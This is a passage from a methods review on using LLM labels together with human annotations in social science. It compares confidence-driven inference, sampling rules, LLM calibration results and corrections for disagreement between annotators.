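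This would explain why the gain hardly depended on the quality of the labels. On the seven-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings were so poor that they could have contributed only a few points of the 240%. A program can find first-person plurals in advance, so a researcher without an LLM could also choose more of the texts that contain them. The human-only method did not do this, which makes the LLM look more useful than it was. The explanation doesn't apply to the odds ratio or the political shares, where Gligorić and colleagues based the sampling on the predicted error alone.

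Gligorić and colleagues found the confidence scores calibrated in all three settings, in the loose sense that accuracy was higher among texts with higher stated confidence. GPT-4o seldom reported complete certainty. In their later lecture, they say verbalized confidence was the most useful measure of uncertainty in their experiments, and they list LLMs with uncalibrated predictions as an open problem.

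To test how much the method relies on good confidence scores, Zrnic and colleagues added random noise to the scores on the stance task and clipped the results to the range 0 to 1. Without noise, GPT-4o's confidence was clearly higher on average when its label was right (t = 9.08), but across 2,300 texts that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.19 between confidence and being right. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.89 on the 0-to-1 scale, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

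With 500 human labels, the gain was 43% without noise and 41% at the highest noise level. At the levels in between, it fluctuated without a clear trend. Coverage stayed between 93% and 95%. The non-adaptive method lost 3%. With 1,150 labels, the gain fell from 28% to 26%, compared with 17% for the non-adaptive method.

Gligorić and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to poor confidence scores, and they attribute that robustness to power tuning. But the scores also seem to have contributed little on this task, since the noisiest run kept nearly all of the gain. When confidence is mostly noise, the error model has almost nothing to learn from, so the sampling should be close to uniform. That makes the noisiest run a fair substitute for a comparison the paper lacks, uniform sampling with a tuned λ.

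The noise experiment's results also differ from the main results. For the same task and the same 500 human labels, the gain is 43% in the noise experiment and 103% in the main table, while the non-adaptive method loses 3% in the former and gains 14% in the latter. Chance cannot explain these differences, because the gain varied by about 13 points between trials, so an average over 100 trials should be accurate to within two or three points. The GPT-3.5 results, 83% and −11%, do not match either. Gligorić and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy in the published version, so the gain for climate stance is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

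## Later tests of the method and of its assumptions

Gligorić and colleagues tested five target quantities on three datasets. Baumann and colleagues tried the method on 37 labelling tasks, with 18 LLMs and 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis concerns a difference between two groups of texts, for example that British Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A logistic regression on the full set of human labels gave the reference answer. They counted how often other methods disagreed with this answer at the usual 5% significance level. A false positive is a significant difference where the reference shows none, and a missed effect is the reverse.

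With GPT-4o's labels alone, 26% of the hypotheses without a difference produced a false positive. Where there was a difference, the regression missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. If half of the hypotheses a researcher tests are true, nearly a third of the significant results would be wrong. A dishonest researcher could get even more false positives by choosing which model and prompt to report, because for 94% of the hypotheses without a difference, at least one of the tested combinations showed a significant difference.

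### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

In Baumann and colleagues' tests, simply replacing a few of the LLM's labels with human labels and keeping the rest left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, as the theory predicts.

But the corrected methods missed more true effects than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, analyses that used only those labels missed the fewest true effects at any given rate of false positives.

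Most of the missed effects result from having few human labels. Suppose people would call 50% of the texts in one group polite and 40% in another, and the corpus has 2,500 texts from each. Human labels for the whole corpus would almost certainly show the difference. With a random sample of 100 texts, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the difference, and a test would detect it only 17% of the time. An LLM that raised the effective sample size by 30% would increase this to 21%. A sample of 1,000 texts would raise it to 89%.

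The uncorrected mixtures miss fewer effects because their intervals are too narrow, which also leads to their many false positives. Baumann and colleagues suggest using them when missed effects are the main worry, as in replication studies. That advice is hard to accept, since about a third of hypotheses with no true difference would still test as significant.

The result for human labels alone is harder to square with the theory, because power tuning should keep LLM labels from doing harm. Part of the answer may be that the LLMs had little to add. As Sfyraki and Wang note, Florian Dorner and colleagues and Mani and colleagues both showed in 2025 how much depends on the correlation between the LLM's labels and the true ones. For an average, with uniform sampling and the best λ, the variance formula gives:

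effective sample size = human labels / (1 − (1 − b) × r²)

Here r is the correlation and b is the fraction of texts that people label. If the two labels are equally common and the LLM mislabels each equally often, an LLM that is right 70% of the time has a correlation of 0.4 and can raise the effective sample size by at most 19%, however many texts it labels. An LLM that is right 85% of the time can nearly double the effective sample size when people label a tiny fraction of the corpus, but raises it by only 17% when they label 70%.

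Both limits applied in the tests by Baumann and colleagues. Unless they state otherwise, they average their results over all 18 LLMs, some of which have only about a billion parameters. In four of the tasks, 1,000 human labels covered more than half of the texts.

Their version of the sampling rule may also have reduced the method's advantage. They describe sampling in proportion to the predicted error, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in. For regressions, the original rule also uses a text's influence on the coefficient, which they don't mention. This factor probably produced the largest gain in the original experiments. Without it, the choice between uniform sampling, sampling the least confident texts and sampling by learned error made little difference.

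Small samples also caused trouble, because the error model started from only 25 labels. When the estimate became unstable, the procedure set λ to 0, which left only the human labels from an uneven sample. These usually give a less precise answer than the same number of labels drawn uniformly. Baumann and colleagues don't separate these causes, so their result is good evidence of how the method performs as a researcher might apply it to an arbitrary task, but weaker evidence of its limits.

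### Sampling directly by stated confidence

Li and colleagues tested a simpler version of confidence-driven inference that skips the error model and samples texts in proportion to 1 minus the stated confidence. They used GPT-4o labels and confidence scores collected by Gligorić and colleagues to estimate the share of right-leaning articles, the relation between hedges and politeness, and the share of headlines that contain misinformation. The intervals were often wide, because very high stated confidence leads to very small sampling probabilities.

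The 1,000 texts from the worked example show how this happens. The LLM is right on 95% of the 800 easier texts and 60% of the 200 harder ones. Suppose it states a confidence of 0.99 for the easier texts and 0.54 for the harder ones, errors of only four and six points. With a budget of 200 human labels, the shortcut then samples each easier text with probability 0.02 and each harder one with probability 0.92.

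| Sampling rule | π for easier / harder texts | Expected human labels, easier / harder | Effective sample size (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.2 / 0.2 | 160 / 40 | 342 |
| 1 minus stated confidence | 0.02 / 0.92 | 16 / 184 | 113 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.11 / 0.56 | 88 / 112 | 393 |
| Best geometric blend of the two | 0.146 / 0.414 | 117 / 83 | 419 |

The effective sample size falls to 113, well below the 200 human labels. The easier texts contain 40 of the LLM's 120 mistakes. People will find fewer than one of these on average, and any they find gets a weight of 50. Power tuning raises the effective sample size only to 118.

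As a remedy, Li and colleagues blend the shortcut with uniform sampling and use the data to choose how much of each to use. In their preferred version, each text's new probability is proportional to π^(1−ρ) × u^ρ, where π is its original probability and u is the uniform one. At ρ = 0, this is the original rule, and at ρ = 1, it is uniform sampling. The researcher estimates the LLM's squared error for each text, divides it by the text's new probability, and picks the ρ that minimizes the average of these ratios. In the example, the best ρ is about 0.73, which gives the same probabilities as the optimal plan.

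Wrong error estimates can lead to the wrong ρ. The full procedure therefore assumes that the true errors may differ from the estimates by up to some limit, and picks the ρ that does best in the worst case within that limit. A larger limit moves the plan closer to uniform sampling. In the three text tasks, the blend was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or the shortcut, and was sometimes much better than both. Li and colleagues set the limit by cross-validation, and acknowledge that a poorly chosen limit can put the plan too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

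Learning the errors first, as confidence-driven inference does, reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In a survey about approval of a presidential candidate's messaging, Li and colleagues sampled people in proportion to a learned estimate of the model's error. The variance was much higher than under uniform sampling when they had few labels to learn from, but lower when they had more. The worst-case step is essential in this setting. Without it, the procedure would always choose ρ = 0, because a rule built from the error estimates is optimal according to those same estimates. These experiments kept the model's predictions at full weight, so they test only the sampling rule, not all of confidence-driven inference.

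Sfyraki and Wang are more sceptical of choosing cases by uncertainty at all. They compared three procedures for estimating an average on politeness scores, wine ratings, survey answers and simulated data. The first was Zrnic and Candès's mix of uncertainty-based and uniform sampling. In the second, the sampling probability did not depend on the case at hand and soon settled at a constant rate. Both updated their prediction model as labels came in. The third sampled uniformly and never updated its prediction model. The first two gave intervals of similar width, with the second doing marginally better on two of the four datasets, and the third did worse than both. On these tasks, the benefit seems to have come from improving the predictions rather than from choosing which cases to check.

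They also offer a theoretical argument, but it covers only rules that don't use information about the current case, for which a constant rate is the natural choice. A rule that does use such information can still do better when some cases are much harder than others and the researcher can tell which. Even then, the gain may be modest. In the example, the optimal plan narrows the interval by about 10% compared with uniform sampling, and a mediocre error model could easily eliminate that gain.

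### Calibration in newer models

Better confidence scores would make the errors easier to learn. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, stated confidence did not match accuracy very well, although GPT-4o did better than the average of the 18 LLMs on most tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 newer LLMs. They asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 in each labelling prompt and calculated each LLM's expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, so 0 is perfect.

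Across 15 social science tasks, the median error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. For the other 16 LLMs, it ranged from 0.167 to 0.333. On the median task, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 86% of the texts and was right on only 64% of those. Claude Opus 5 gave that much confidence for 26% of the texts and was right on 86% of them. DeepSeek V3.2 often gave no usable confidence.

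Some recent models are well calibrated, but a researcher can't assume that every new model is, or that good calibration on one task carries over to another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed label instead of text. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 78% of the texts and was right on 38% of them. The labels from all 19 LLMs scored below the published figure for random guessing on that task.

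Confidence scores can be an unsafe guide to sampling even when calibration error is low. In the worked example, the LLM's calibration error would be 0.044, lower than the median for any of the 19 LLMs, but sampling directly by its confidence still worked very badly. A small open model in Ibrahim and Zaki's study had a fairly low calibration error of 0.128, but its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

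### When human labels conflict

All of these tests treat the human label as correct. Baumann and colleagues made that assumption safer by removing texts on which the annotators disagreed. For many questions about politeness or offence, removing such texts would discard part of what the researcher wants to know.

Mehrotra and colleagues' method, perspective-driven inference, preserves disagreement among annotators by estimating a separate average for each demographic group, such as the mean offensiveness rating among people over 50. Like the original method, it corrects the LLM's ratings with human ones, but its error model predicts the LLM's mistakes from the annotator's demographic profile instead of the LLM's confidence. It also collects more ratings from people whose views the LLM predicts badly.

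They tested it on 1-to-5 ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with 1,000 human ratings for each task. Each trial used about 200 of these, with a target of 90% coverage. The table gives their results for GPT-5.2, averaged over three age groups unless noted otherwise. In the persona version, they prompted the LLM to answer as a member of the group. Errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Offensiveness: coverage | Offensiveness: error | Offensiveness: error, age 50+ | Politeness: coverage | Politeness: error | Politeness: error, age 50+ |
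|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM only, no examples | 11.7% | 20.1 | 27.9 | 88.3% | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| LLM only, a few examples | 53.3% | 14.2 | 24.5 | 91.7% | 7.5 | 16.3 |
| LLM only, persona | 13.3% | 19.7 | 28.4 | 93.3% | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Correction, uniform sampling | 95.0% | 3.9 | 5.6 | 95.0% | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Perspective-driven inference | 95.0% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 93.3% | 7.1 | 11.2 |

GPT-5.2's offensiveness ratings were useless as a substitute for human ones, and telling the model to adopt a persona hardly helped. For people aged 35 to 49, none of the intervals based on the persona ratings contained the group's average. The correction fixed this with both sampling methods.

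The case for the new sampling rule is weaker. Uniform sampling was more accurate on average in both tasks, and perspective-driven inference did better only for people over 50. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore present the rule as a way to help the groups that LLMs represent worst rather than as a general improvement. The benefit for offensiveness, 5.2 points against 5.6, is small enough that it could be due to chance in 20 trials.

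For people aged 18 to 34, the error on offensiveness rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, although they supplied almost as many ratings as before (85 instead of 87). The increase therefore can't come simply from moving ratings to older people. One possible cause is that the rule also uses traits such as gender and education, which gives people within an age group unequal weights. The rule also samples in proportion to the predicted squared error instead of its square root, which removes the advantage over uniform sampling for an overall average. In simulations, the method was most useful when a group made up less than 10% of the data and the LLM's error rate for it was more than 20 points higher.

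Sometimes, though, annotators disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, consider projects in which ordinary coders label a random sample of the texts and an expert reviews some of their work. Trusting the coders would carry their mistakes into the correction, but using only the expert's labels would waste the other labels.

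Their method corrects twice. It uses the expert's labels to correct the coders, and then uses the corrected coder labels to correct the LLM. For each text, the value that enters the analysis is:

g + (R/π) × (m − g) + (RV/(πρ)) × (A − m)

Here A is the expert's label, g is a prediction of A from the LLM's output and other known features of the text, and m is a better prediction that also uses the coders' labels. R is 1 if coders labelled the text, which happens with probability π, and V is 1 if the expert then reviewed it, which happens with probability ρ (not the same ρ as in the sampling blend).

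Suppose g is 0.8, the coders disagree, making m 0.5, and the expert would choose 0. With π = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the text contributes 0.8 if nobody checks it, −2.2 if only the coders do, and −12.2 if the expert does too. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−2.2) + 0.05 × (−12.2) = 0, which is the expert's label. As in confidence-driven inference, poor predictions do not bias the result if the researcher knows both probabilities.

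In simulations and in tests on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the intervals had the intended coverage. When the coders' labels contained useful information, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. A researcher using only the expert would need about 23% to 45% more labels to get the same improvement.

This works when researchers have an expert whose decision they are willing to treat as final. An expert could settle the label for the joke about a women's studies degree, but the estimate would then describe the expert's standard, not how younger or older readers react.
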